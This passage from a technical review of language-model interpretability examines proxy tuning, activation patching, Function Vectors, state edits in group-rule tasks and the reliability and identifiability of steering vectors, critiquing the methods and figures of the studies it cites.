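
$$\tilde z = z_{\text{small, tuned}} + (z_{\text{large}} - z_{\text{small, base}})$$

This sum is identical to the first, but it describes a small tuned model that gains the benefits of greater size, rather than a large model that gains the benefits of tuning.

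The base and trained models can agree on most tokens even if training changed a lot. Ouyang and colleagues gave the base model the trained model's text up to each point, so it could continue reasoning that it might never have started. In a 1,000-token solution, a 5% disagreement rate means the base model would have written something else in about 50 places, many of them where the trained model checks a step or changes its approach.

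These experiments do establish sufficiency at the level of the output. A large base model plus a stream of small corrections to its logits is enough to produce much better solutions, and the large model can continue sensibly from text that it would not have written alone. But the success of the method doesn't tell us what training would have changed inside the large model. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) sets out the identity behind proxy tuning:

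$$z_{\text{tuned}} = z_{\text{base}} + (z_{\text{tuned}} - z_{\text{base}})$$

This holds for any two models with the same vocabulary. Proxy tuning works when the bracketed term is similar in small and large models, which could happen even if training produced it through different mechanisms in each.

### Looking for the cause inside the model

To test Zou's claim, a researcher would have to intervene in the merged model's layers. They could merge the two adapters only in the last ten layers, using only the SFT adapter elsewhere, and then do the reverse. If the conflict arises in the late layers, markers should return in the first case but not in the second. The researcher could also run the merged model and the SFT-only model on identical text, so that differences in what the models have already written aren't mistaken for differences in their hidden states, and patch hidden states between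 them in both directions, one layer at a time.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran a related experiment on Qwen3 models, which users can run with reasoning on or off. The weights and task are the same in both modes, so hidden states are easier to compare than between differently trained models. On some instructions, the model succeeded in one mode and failed in the other. Patching hidden states while the model read the prompt reversed the outcome in 32–58% of these cases for instructions about exact form, such as avoiding commas, and in 14–40% for instructions that require planning across the whole answer. These figures are averages over layers, so they don't show where the difference arises, but comparing the same patches layer by layer could help locate it.

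There is evidence that early layers matter for a related behaviour, backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, using the same DeepSeek model as Zou's main result. Their steering vector came from activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked. It worked best around layer 10 of 32, well before Zou's last 6 to 10 layers.

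Ward and colleagues also checked whether the vector works only by raising the logit of "Wait". A vector taken from the base model's activations at layer 10 did not raise that logit directly, yet it made the reasoning model backtrack. Vectors from later layers did raise it directly but were less effective. Adding random noise also increased the use of "Wait" somewhat, so they needed to compare the vector with noise and other control vectors. They stress that they found only part of the mechanism, since the direction is often active when the model doesn't backtrack.

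The same check would be useful for *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), which steered the hidden states of base models with vectors for different kinds of reasoning. For Qwen2.5-14B on school mathematics, 65% of the steered positions received a vector for restating the problem and 35% received one for commenting on the reasoning. Either kind of vector might work mostly by making certain phrases more likely.

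Experiments also need a better outcome measure than the number of markers. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking Inertia* that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its reasoning mode switched off, still wrote explicit inferences in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) describes a Qwen3 model that left its reasoning block empty and then wrote "wait" in the answer. Suppressing the tag can therefore move the reasoning elsewhere in the response. Lei and colleagues had a separate model judge whether the text before the answer contained an inference, and human annotators agreed with its judgements 98.8% of the time. Zou could have used this measure to test whether the intervention removed reasoning or only the markers that usually accompany it.

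### What logit interventions are good for

Changing the logits can control a model's output without showing how the layers produced it. A developer can stop a model from writing a certain tag by setting the tag's logit to a large negative number, without knowing why the model would have written it. Proxy tuning is useful for the same reason. Liu and colleagues used it to update GPT-3.5, whose weights and activations are not public, and raised its accuracy on questions about recent news from 54.2% to 56.5%.

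Changing the logits is also a good way to test what an emitted word does, because the word itself is the proposed cause. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* by Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tests whether reasoning models need the words they use to interrupt themselves, such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". Their method, NoWait, prevents a model from writing these words. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, it shortened QwQ-32B's average response from 15,240 tokens to 10,548, while accuracy went from 66.7% to 68.0%. The models still checked their work, but less often and using different words. Accuracy fell on some visual problems, by as much as 7 points.

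In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. Suppressing words such as "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore" considerably reduced accuracy, while suppressing the same number of other tokens had little effect. The different word lists may explain the disagreement, because NoWait doesn't suppress "So" or "Therefore", which introduce conclusions. Suppressing each group of words separately in the same models would test this explanation.

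## Editing a tracked state compared with steering by a task vector

Later layers process a change to a hidden activation, whereas no layers come after the logits. The later layers may compute with the new value, or the change may only push them towards a different answer. To tell which has happened, a researcher needs to know what should follow from the new value. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, built a task whose exact rules determine this. They then asked whether Function Vectors, a common kind of steering vector, work the same way as editing the tracked state.

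### A state with a hidden bit

The model reads a list of moves and writes down the state after each one. A state consists of two visible bits, $x$ and $y$, and a hidden bit, $h$. Each move flips one visible bit, so the visible part depends only on how many moves of each kind there were. The hidden bit also depends on their order. (It is hidden only in the sense that counting the moves doesn't reveal it. The model writes it out as a token of its own, next to the visible part.)

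Shih and colleagues took the rules from two mathematical groups, the quaternion group $Q_8$ and the dihedral group $D_8$. These are the only groups with eight elements in which the order of operations matters. Two of the four moves are enough to show how the rules work:

| Move | Visible bits | Hidden bit in $Q_8$ | Hidden bit in $D_8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | flips $x$ | flips if $x$ was 1 | flips if $x$ was 1 |
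| T | flips $y$ | flips if exactly one of $x$ and $y$ was 1 | flips if $x$ was 1 |

Write (00, 0) for the state with visible bits 00 and hidden bit 0. From there, Q followed by T leads to (11, 1), while T followed by Q leads to (11, 0). The hidden bit always follows a rule of the form

$$h_{\text{next}} = h \oplus f(x, y, \text{move})$$

where $\oplus$ means that $h$ flips if $f$ is 1 and stays the same if $f$ is 0.

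For each group, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with 28 layers, on 11,346 examples of one to six moves. The training text contained the state after every move. For comparison, they also trained a model on the same moves with only the final state as the target, and kept the original model.

### Following one edit through one move

Suppose that the model has just written (11, 1) in the $Q_8$ task. At the token for the hidden bit, before layer 12, the researchers change the activation to resemble the one for (11, 0). The text still shows a hidden bit of 1. They then check which hidden bit the model predicts for the next state:

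| Next move | From the original state (11, 1) | From the edited state (11, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| T | (10, 1) | (10, 0) |
| Q | (01, 0) | (01, 1) |

If the edit only made the model more likely to write 0, the prediction would be correct after T but wrong after Q. For the prediction to be correct after both, later layers have to combine the edited value with the move.

The edit is

$$\tilde z = z + \Pi_U\big(\mu(\tilde s) - \mu(s)\big)$$

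$z$ is the activation, $s$ is the written state and $\tilde s$ is the same state with its hidden bit flipped. $\mu(s)$ and $\mu(\tilde s)$ are the average activations over other examples in those states, and $\Pi_U$ keeps only the part of their difference that lies in a subspace $U$. The researchers chose $U$ to capture how the averages change with the hidden bit when the visible bits stay the same. The edit is called low-rank because $U$ has only 16 of the activation's 3,584 dimensions.

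Edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or in dimensions outside $U$, set the next bit only about 2% of the time. Replacing the whole activation with the average for the edited state worked no better than changing the part in $U$. The edit reached full strength with one dimension for $Q_8$ and two for $D_8$.

### Does the model compute from the edited state?

Shih and colleagues ran three tests. The simplest checks whether the next hidden bit is the one the rules give for the edited state. In the move-swap test, they keep the edited state and change the move, using cases where the rules give different bits for the two moves.

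The continuation test checks whether the model copies the next state from the patched activation. The activation at one state could already contain the next state, because the prompt lists all the moves before the model starts writing. The researchers therefore patch in an activation from a real run that passed through the edited state but continued to the opposite hidden bit. If the model copies that continuation, it will write the wrong bit for the current move.

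The table shows how often the model predicted the right bit for the edited state and the current move. It includes a second model, Mistral-7B, which the researchers trained in the same way.

| Model and group | Basic test | Move-swap test | Continuation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, $Q_8$ | 80% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen, $D_8$ | 91% | 84% | 90% |
| Mistral, $Q_8$ | 93% | 92% | 93% |
| Mistral, $D_8$ | 94% | 92% | 94% |

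(For the last two tests, Shih and colleagues report the gap between the rates of right and wrong bits. The gaps for Qwen are 0.57 and 0.68 in the move-swap test and 0.60 and 0.81 in the continuation test. A gap of 0.60 corresponds to 80% right and 20% wrong.)

These tests give good evidence that the model uses the edited value as a state, but they partly overlap. The hidden bit has only two values, so a model that copied the pasted continuation would make the same wrong prediction as one that ignored the edit. In Mistral, the continuation gap can be calculated exactly from the basic score in both groups, so the continuation test adds no information there. A task whose hidden variable had three or more values could distinguish copying, ignoring and recomputing, because each could lead to a different answer.

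The original models and those trained only on final answers scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. A linear probe could read the current hidden bit perfectly in all of them, since that bit is the token in the text, but they showed no sign of using it to compute. The comparison doesn't rule out an internal state in models without trace training, because they may track the moves somewhere other than at this token.

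In these tests, the researchers supplied the correct trace up to the edit. They also let Qwen write its own traces and kept only those that were correct up to that point. They kept 46% of traces in $Q_8$ and 77% in $D_8$. In the kept traces, the edit set the next bit in 66% of cases in $Q_8$ and 90% in $D_8$. The $Q_8$ result fell below the 70% threshold they had set beforehand.

The final answer agreed with the edited state in 72% of cases in $Q_8$ and 85% in $D_8$. This agreement over several moves is weaker evidence about hidden states than the first step is, because once the model has written the next state, it can read the changed value from its own text, as it can after a change to the logits.

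### One route or several

A model may use a simple edit through a complicated mechanism. Shih and colleagues blocked attention links in Qwen to find out how the edited bit reaches the next prediction. Each link carries information from one earlier token, at one layer, to the position that predicts the next bit.

In $Q_8$, blocking a single link at layer 22 removed 94% of the model's preference for the edited next state over the original one. Blocking the corresponding link from the visible part of the state made almost no difference. Of the 38 candidates tested, no other removed more than about 15% of the preference, and layer 22 stood out again on a second sample.

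In $D_8$, the same link accounted for only 24% of the preference. Blocking four links together removed 68.7% on average over ten samples, two of which the researchers had used to choose the links. Blocking these four did more damage than blocking 99.6% of random sets of four links. It also did more damage than the sum of the effects of blocking each link separately, as one would expect if the links were partly redundant. $D_8$ therefore stores the bit in two dimensions but uses several routes to update it, and about a third of the effect remains unexplained.

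Most behaviours have no known update rule, so researchers need a more general version of these tests. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, distinguish hidden states by their effects on many later operations, such as comparing, inverting or composing what the model has read. They store each state before choosing the operation, so the state can't contain information about which one will follow. Two states that give the same immediate answer count as different if they lead to different answers later.

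With this method, Ma and colleagues found that a single code shared by all the operations described the states of two models more compactly than separate codes did. They also tried the method on 16 small networks whose structure they knew, and it identified 14 correctly. It wrongly found a shared state in one of the 12 networks that lacked one, an error rate of 8.3%, which is above their 5% tolerance. The results apply only to the operations they tested.

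### How to build a Function Vector

A language model can infer a task from examples in its prompt. Given "dog → perro, cat → gato, house →", it continues with "casa". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task to the last token, where the model produces its answer. Their procedure has three steps:

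1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples of the task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "dog" might lead to "gato". Run the model on these prompts, replace one head's output at a time with its average from the first step, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Select the heads with the largest effects across all tasks. The sum of their average outputs for one task is its Function Vector.

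For GPT-J, the vector came from 10 of the model's 448 heads. Adding it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers, raised accuracy over six tasks from 39% to 91% on prompts with shuffled examples and from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts with no examples. These figures count only questions that the model answered correctly when it had ten good examples. The vector for antonyms also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", it raised the share of completions containing the antonym from 0.3% to 67.7%.

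Todd and colleagues conclude that a Function Vector triggers a procedure rather than supplying the answer, partly because adding it in late layers has little effect. This suggests that later layers must process the vector. The result is evidence against the vector acting directly on the logits, but it doesn't show what the later layers do with it.

Shih and colleagues first built a task vector for the $Q_8$ task. Vectors built from example prompts worked poorly, so they used activations from the model's own traces instead. The resulting vector produced the desired next bit in 64% of test cases, compared with 80% for the direct edit. It was also about 2.2 times as large as the edit, and only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the subspace $U$.

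They infer that the task vector does not write directly to the state they had found. But the part of the vector inside $U$ may still matter, because these figures imply that it was between half and four-fifths as large as the whole direct edit. Adding the parts inside and outside $U$ separately would show which one changes the answer.

### Steering compared with the model's own activation

Shih and colleagues then tested what they call the correspondence hypothesis, that a Function Vector recreates the activation the model naturally produces at that layer when it performs the task. If so, transplanting the natural activation should also produce the behaviour, and the vector should work when scaled to the size of the natural change.

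The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B to translate English words into Spanish. Each model's task, layer and strength were chosen because steering worked well with them. The interventions came after layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, at the last token of a prompt with shuffled examples. The natural change was the difference between the activations at that layer and token when the examples were correct and when they were shuffled.

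For each of 64 new prompts per model, they measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of another word from the same set of outputs, such as the past tense of a different verb. Let $\Delta_i(c)$ be the change in this margin on prompt $i$ under intervention $c$. Let $G_i$ be the change when the researchers patch in the natural activation at the chosen layer and again after every later layer. The score is

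$$E(c) = \frac{\text{average of } \Delta_i(c)}{\text{average of } G_i}$$

A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means as much improvement as the repeated patch produces. The table also includes other directions scaled to the same size as the Function Vector.

| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation at the chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
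| Natural activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function Vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function Vector at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the vector's size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change from other prompts, enlarged | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function Vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

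The repeated patch is useful for comparison, but we can learn little about the layers from its success, because it also overwrites the last token's activation after the final layer.

The Function Vectors had lengths of 210.8 in Qwen and 20.2 in Llama, which are 77 and 26 times the median natural changes of 2.74 and 0.78. These lengths rule out the correspondence hypothesis for a typical prompt. In Qwen, the natural activation is typically 2.74 away from the shuffled one, so adding a vector of length 210.8 to the shuffled activation gives a result at least 208 away from the natural one, whatever the vector's direction.

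The failure of natural-sized steering adds less evidence than it seems to, because shrinking Qwen's vector 77-fold reduced its effect about 75-fold, roughly what we would expect if the effect were proportional to size. The one-layer patch is more informative, because the natural activation could have worked even though the vector produced an activation far from it.

Much of the vectors' size came from multipliers of 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama, which the researchers had chosen to get a strong effect. The original procedure adds the vector without enlarging it. Steering can also work with smaller multipliers. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) multiplied the average difference between activations with and without examples by 0.5 to about 5. On Llama-3.1-8B, this gave 83% accuracy for English to Spanish at the best layer and multiplier.

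That comparison isn't exact, because removing the examples probably changes the activation more than shuffling them does. The average also tends to be shorter than a typical individual difference because differences in opposing directions cancel, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains. The ratios of 77 and 26 describe the vectors in this experiment and may not be typical of steering.

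### What the large vectors might be doing

Of the directions tested in Llama, only the Function Vector for the right task clearly helped. In Qwen, the enlarged natural changes and another task's vector worked at least as well as the right vector, so the effect was not specific to the past tense.

The measure may partly explain the Qwen result. Both words it compares are valid outputs of the task, so a vector that carries no information about tense could raise the score by making the model rely more on the word in the question and less on the shuffled examples. Model, task, layer and strength all varied together, so the contrast doesn't show that Qwen models are generally less selective than Llama models.

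Another experiment tested whether the vector quickly creates a task state that no longer depends on it. The researchers took 14 vectors across four tasks, added each at its usual layer, and subtracted it at a later layer. Subtraction removes the vector but leaves any changes that the layers in between made in response. When they subtracted the vector early, its task-specific effect disappeared. Much of the effect survived only if they waited until layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama.

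By those depths, unrelated directions had also begun to affect the answer. The experiment therefore gives no sign of an early, self-sustaining task state, and it doesn't show what the intermediate layers do with the vector while it is present.

Shih and colleagues also tested whether the vector favours whichever answer is correct. They assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%. If the vector favoured correct answers in general, its effect should have switched labels too. Instead, it moved both models slightly away from the correct label. In Qwen, it also pushed more strongly towards one label, regardless of which was correct.

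These results are evidence against several simple explanations of how steering works, but they don't establish another one. A vector this large could also affect the model through pathways that stay inactive on ordinary text.

### Why the natural activation may have failed

The one-layer patch tested whether the activation at the last token was sufficient when everything else was computed from the shuffled prompt. The patch failed, but the model may still use that activation, perhaps as one input to an AND circuit like the one Heimersheim and Nanda describe.

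Suppose that producing the right Spanish word requires both the state of the last token after layer 8 and information that later heads read from the examples. Restoring the correct state in a run with shuffled examples may not improve the answer, because the later heads still read the shuffled examples. But putting the state from the shuffled run into a run with correct examples could ruin the answer. This corrupting patch would then show that the state is needed, which the restoring patch did not.

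The choice of layer is probably an even bigger problem. Shih and colleagues built their vectors from three heads in Qwen and one in Llama, all in layers after the one they patched. The natural activation at the patched layer therefore can't yet contain these heads' output, and after the patch the heads still attend to the shuffled examples. The Function Vector supplies their usual output early, so the natural activation at an early layer isn't a close counterpart to it.

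The best layer for steering need not be the one where the model's own activation carries the task. On Llama-3.1-8B, Nadaf found that adding a vector at layer 4 produced the right capital city in 88% of cases. In ordinary runs without examples, the logit lens placed the right capital among its top ten words in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) reports that examples make the same model's hidden states clearly more aligned with the task only from about layers 18 to 20. That measure also uses the unembedding, so it shares the logit lens's weakness in earlier layers.

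Patching in a natural activation at one token can be very effective when researchers search for the best layer. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took the activation at the last token of a prompt with examples and patched it into a prompt without any. The first prompt ended with a different question, to avoid copying the answer. At the best middle layer, the patched models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples. With neither the examples nor the patch, they reached only 10–20% of that accuracy.

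Hendel and colleagues also patched activations into prompts whose examples showed a conflicting task. In one test, the examples gave the last item of a list, while the patch came from prompts whose examples gave the first. LLaMA 7B gave the first item 78% of the time. A one-layer patch can therefore work despite conflicting examples, which makes the early layer a more likely cause of the failure in Shih and colleagues' experiment.

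The patch may also restore less than a complete description of the task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector acts like a single representative example.

For some tasks, no single token seems to hold enough information about the task. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked LLaMA 7B to learn a rule that depends on the length of a string of letters. With good examples, the model was right 78% of the time. Patching the last token's activations into a run with uninformative examples gave 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Patching those of all the examples' answer tokens gave 66%. In a simpler task, naming capital cities, the information was at the examples' answer tokens in earlier layers and moved to the last token in later layers.

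In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in three Gemma models. Patching one token at one layer worked well for 12 of 14 simple tasks, but for two counting tasks it recovered less than half of the accuracy that examples gave. When the examples combined several different tasks, the patch usually restored only the first. Li and colleagues suggest that tasks that require the model to track a state may depend on several tokens or layers.

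Patching one token at a time can miss a tracked state. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), patching layer 18 at any single token near the end of the prompt had no visible effect, but patching all 34 tokens at once had a large effect.

The successful state edit had an advantage because Shih and colleagues had trained the model to write the hidden bit as one token and knew exactly where to change it. The examples in the translation task don't require the model to store everything it has inferred in one place. A fairer comparison would patch natural activations after the heads that supply the Function Vector, at both the last token and the examples' answer tokens.

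## Steering vectors for traits such as formality and sentiment

Function Vectors make a model perform a task, but researchers more often use steering vectors to change the manner of a response, for instance to make it more formal or cheerful. There is no exact rule for what the model should compute when steered this way, so the evidence is usually just that the responses changed.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, follow the usual recipe for a trait vector. They write 50 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt $x^+$ calls for the trait and the other, $x^-$, calls for its opposite. One pair for formality asks the model to draft a professional email about quarterly performance and to text a friend about how the quarter went. They record the activation $h$ at a middle layer for each prompt and average the differences:

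$$v = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\big[h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\big]$$

Averaging tends to cancel differences that vary from pair to pair, but it keeps those that the pairs share. For example, emails are usually longer than text messages, so if most of the pairs contrast an email with a text message, $v$ will also include the difference in length.

Researchers add a steering vector $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the model's activations while it writes. If the responses become more formal as $\alpha$ rises, they often conclude that $v$ represents formality in the model. Venkatesh and Kurapath object that this conclusion assumes that only the direction $v$ could have produced the change. They call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from rescaled copies, gives the same outputs on all prompts and at all strengths, and they argue that steering vectors are not identifiable.

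### Directions that the logits ignore

A small change to an activation changes the logits $z$ almost in proportion:

$$z(h + \alpha v) \approx z(h) + \alpha J(x)\,v$$

$J(x)$, the Jacobian, records how fast each logit changes with each entry of the activation on prompt $x$. Its null space contains every vector $v_0$ for which $J(x)v_0 = 0$. These are the directions in which a small change leaves all the logits as they were, so adding one of them to the steering vector makes no difference:

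$$J(x)(v + v_0) = J(x)v + J(x)v_0 = J(x)v$$

Any multiple of $v_0$ would also work, so one such direction gives infinitely many vectors with the same effect. For example, if the logits depended only on the first two entries of a three-entry activation, the steering vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 7) would have the same effect.

The algebra is correct, but it requires a nonzero direction that has no effect on the logits. The Jacobian has one column for each entry of the activation and one row for each token in the vocabulary. For Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models in the study, it has 4,096 columns and about 128,000 rows. With so many more rows than columns, every nonzero direction may affect at least one logit, in which case the null space contains only the zero vector.

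Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this possibility but argue that only a few dimensions matter in practice, 57 in Llama and 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. They based these figures on how each model's activations varied over 200 prompts, which doesn't show which changes affect the logits. A direction in which ordinary activations hardly vary may still have a large effect when a researcher pushes along it. If the researchers recorded one activation per prompt, the count could not have exceeded 199 in any model, because 200 points vary in at most 199 dimensions. They concede that they did not check whether the dimensions in which activations vary are the ones that affect the logits.

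The proof also considers one prompt at a time, whereas the definition of identifiability covers all prompts. For $v$ and $v + v_0$ to be equivalent, $v_0$ must lie in the null space of every prompt. At the end of the network, for example, the model normalises the final vector before the unembedding, so lengthening that vector leaves the logits unchanged. But the direction of the final vector differs between prompts, so a push that has no effect on one prompt's logits changes another's. If each prompt has no other direction that leaves its logits unchanged, no direction does so for every prompt.

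Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that extra prompts do not help if they all share a null space. This is true, but they assume that the prompts share one and do not measure it. A researcher could test the assumption by finding a direction that has almost no effect on many prompts, scaling it to the length of the steering vector, and comparing the logits on new prompts with and without it added.

### Adding a random direction

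Venkatesh and Kurapath steered instruction-tuned versions of the two models towards formality, politeness, positive sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, and had separate classifiers score the responses. They compared steering with $v$ to steering with $v + v_\perp$, where $v_\perp$ is a random direction perpendicular to $v$, and to steering with the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. They measured each effect with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

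| Comparison with $v$ | Llama, range of $d$ over five traits | Qwen, range of $d$ over five traits |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ plus a random direction, average of 10 | 0.06–0.19 | 0.09–0.16 |
| $v$ plus a random direction, average of 50 | 0.08–0.27 | 0.10–0.29 |
| First principal component (sign of $d$ ignored) | 0.07–0.23 | 0.01–0.25 |

In another experiment, random additions gave $d$ values of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifier scores for these traits. But greater variance should make $d$ smaller, because $d$ divides by the standard deviation.

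Most of the random additions made little difference to the scores, but we should expect this even if the model had exactly one direction for formality. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction, and its typical component along that direction is only 1/64 of its length. The sum $v + v_\perp$ therefore contains all of $v$ and has almost the same component along the formality direction. In the main tests $v_\perp$ also had a length of only 1, so the addition was minor if $v$ was much longer. These results therefore don't count against a single formality direction. Support for a rival explanation would require a vector that works without the active part of $v$.

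The random directions were not in the null space either. When Venkatesh and Kurapath gave $v_\perp$ the same length as $v$, adding it moved Qwen's logits 85% to 105% as far as $v$ itself had moved them. In Llama the figures were 54% to 84%. A direction in the null space would have moved them by approximately nothing. (Some of this movement may be an equal shift in every logit, which would leave the probabilities unchanged.)

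They emphasise that adding $v_\perp$ changed the logits less than replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length did. For Qwen, the ratio of the two changes was between 0.67 and 0.73. But a replacement removes $v$ as well as adding the random vector, so it moves the activation $\sqrt{2}$ times as far as adding $v_\perp$ does. If all directions affected the logits equally, the ratio would be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, which is within the range reported for Qwen.

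Venkatesh and Kurapath also suggest that the visible part of a random addition changes the logits in no consistent direction, so its effects on the trait average out. This is a plausible explanation of the classifier scores, but it implies that the two vectors produce different but equally formal outputs, which is a weaker equivalence than the one they define.

### Near-opposite vectors with similar scores

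The principal component could have been a real alternative to $v$, because it need not contain $v$. The cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions, ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. It was lowest for sentiment in Llama, where the vectors point in largely opposite directions but $d$ was only 0.19.

This result means little unless each vector steers the model. Two vectors with almost no effect would also have similar scores, such as 0.51 and 0.52 when the average sentiment score without steering is 0.50. Venkatesh and Kurapath don't report how far the principal component moves sentiment from its unsteered level, or how they chose its sign. The sign is arbitrary, since the activations vary just as much along $-v_2$ as along $v_2$, but in the linear approximation the two directions have opposite effects. If $v_2$ makes the text as cheerful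 as $v$ does, $-v_2$ should make it gloomier, and the similarity in scores would disappear if the software had returned the other sign. Cohen's $d$ also compares averages, so two vectors can score alike while affecting different prompts.

Other studies give better evidence that a trait does not determine a unique steering vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares seven ways of writing the training prompts. They produced vectors with different directions but similar overall performance. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used vectors that need no extra training. Each MLP neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and they found that these vectors steer about as well as vectors from trained methods.

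Vectors that point in different directions may still share the part that changes the model's behaviour. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but both contain (1, 0). Similar performance therefore doesn't show that the model has several independent ways to represent a trait. But Venkatesh and Kurapath's main warning still holds, because the success of $v$ doesn't show which part of it caused the change. A researcher who studies which words $v$ promotes, or how close it lies to the vector for another trait, may be studying a part that has no effect on the behaviour.

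### Adding, removing and random controls together

Replacing the steering vector with a random direction is a more informative control than adding a random direction to it. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) used this control to study what determines which language a model answers in. The study covers seven models with roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters and about 1.32 million responses. Language is easier to score than politeness. For Chinese, Srivastav measured the share of characters in the response that were Chinese.

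To find the direction, Srivastav ran the models on thousands of sentences in two languages and computed the principal components of the activations. The language direction $u$ is the component that separates the two languages best, with its sign chosen so that it points towards the target language. There were three interventions:

$$\text{adding:}\quad h' = h + \alpha\Delta\,u$$

$$\text{removing:}\quad h' = h - \big((h - \mu)\cdot u\big)\,u$$

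$$\text{random control:}\quad h' = h + |\alpha\Delta|\,r$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average distance between the two languages along $u$, $\mu$ is the average activation, and $r$ is a random direction of length 1. The table gives the share of Chinese characters in responses from Qwen 3.5-2B. The push towards Chinese is at layer 18 of 24, with $\alpha = 5$.

| Intervention | Pushing English towards Chinese | Pushing Chinese towards English |
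|---|---|---|
| None | almost 0 | 0.890 |
| Adding the language direction | 0.994 | 0.001 |
| Random direction of the same size | 0.027 | 0.866 |
| Removing the language direction at layer 24 | – | 0.176 |

The random control shows that a push of this size switches the language only if it has the right direction. The contrast is weaker in some larger Qwen models, where random pushes also moved many responses towards English. In those models, part of the effect of steering towards English may come from disturbing the network, which then defaults to its dominant language. That would fit Srivastav's finding that, in all eight comparisons involving English, steering towards it worked over a wider range of settings than steering away from it.

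Some of the successful interventions were also close to the natural difference between languages, unlike the Function Vectors in Shih and colleagues' experiment. At layer 20, for example, $\alpha = 1$ was enough to switch Spanish completely to Chinese.

Removing the direction tests whether the model's existing value along it mattered, which adding a vector cannot show. In Qwen, removal at the last layer affected the output, but removal at early and middle layers changed little, possibly because later layers can recompute the language from the Chinese prompt. Removal at the last layer is also close to changing the logits directly. Srivastav does not call the direction necessary and regards it as part of a broader representation of language. Removing it at every layer in the same run would better test whether it is necessary.

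Srivastav also compared $u$, at matched sizes, with a vector built from average differences, like the trait vectors above. From English to Chinese, $u$ succeeded in 24.5% of cases and the other vector in 11.2%. From Chinese to English, the figures were 47.5% and 25.2%. Researchers can therefore use behaviour to distinguish between two candidate vectors for the same feature, at least when they measure each one's effect against the unsteered model.

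A further test measured whether changing the language also changes the content of the answer. On 200 school science questions, moderate steering made Qwen reason in Chinese 98% of the time. Accuracy fell from 92% to 80.5%, mostly because some responses contained no valid final answer. Of the 174 responses that did contain one, 92.5% were correct. This is some evidence that the model uses the direction as a state, since the rest of its computation continued in the new language. With strong steering, every response contained Chinese and none contained a valid answer.

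### The same vector on different prompts

Steering vectors often work on average but fail on particular prompts. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis or speaking as a caring friend. They used 50 prompts, two ways of building the vectors and many steering strengths, which gave 1.4 million responses. A judge model counted a response as a success if it showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. The researchers excluded cases where the unsteered response already showed the concept.

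Between 11% and 23% of responses succeeded, depending on the model and method. These averages include strengths that were much too low or too high, so a well-tuned vector would do better. But the right strength varied widely between concepts, and less so between prompts. For some concepts, the vector went from having no effect to producing incoherent text within a narrow range of strengths. Surface features such as emojis were harder to produce than broader styles.

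The thesis on unreliable steering vectors studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B and describes vectors that have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on some prompts. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations in the training data pointed in similar directions, and when the activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. The thesis infers that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

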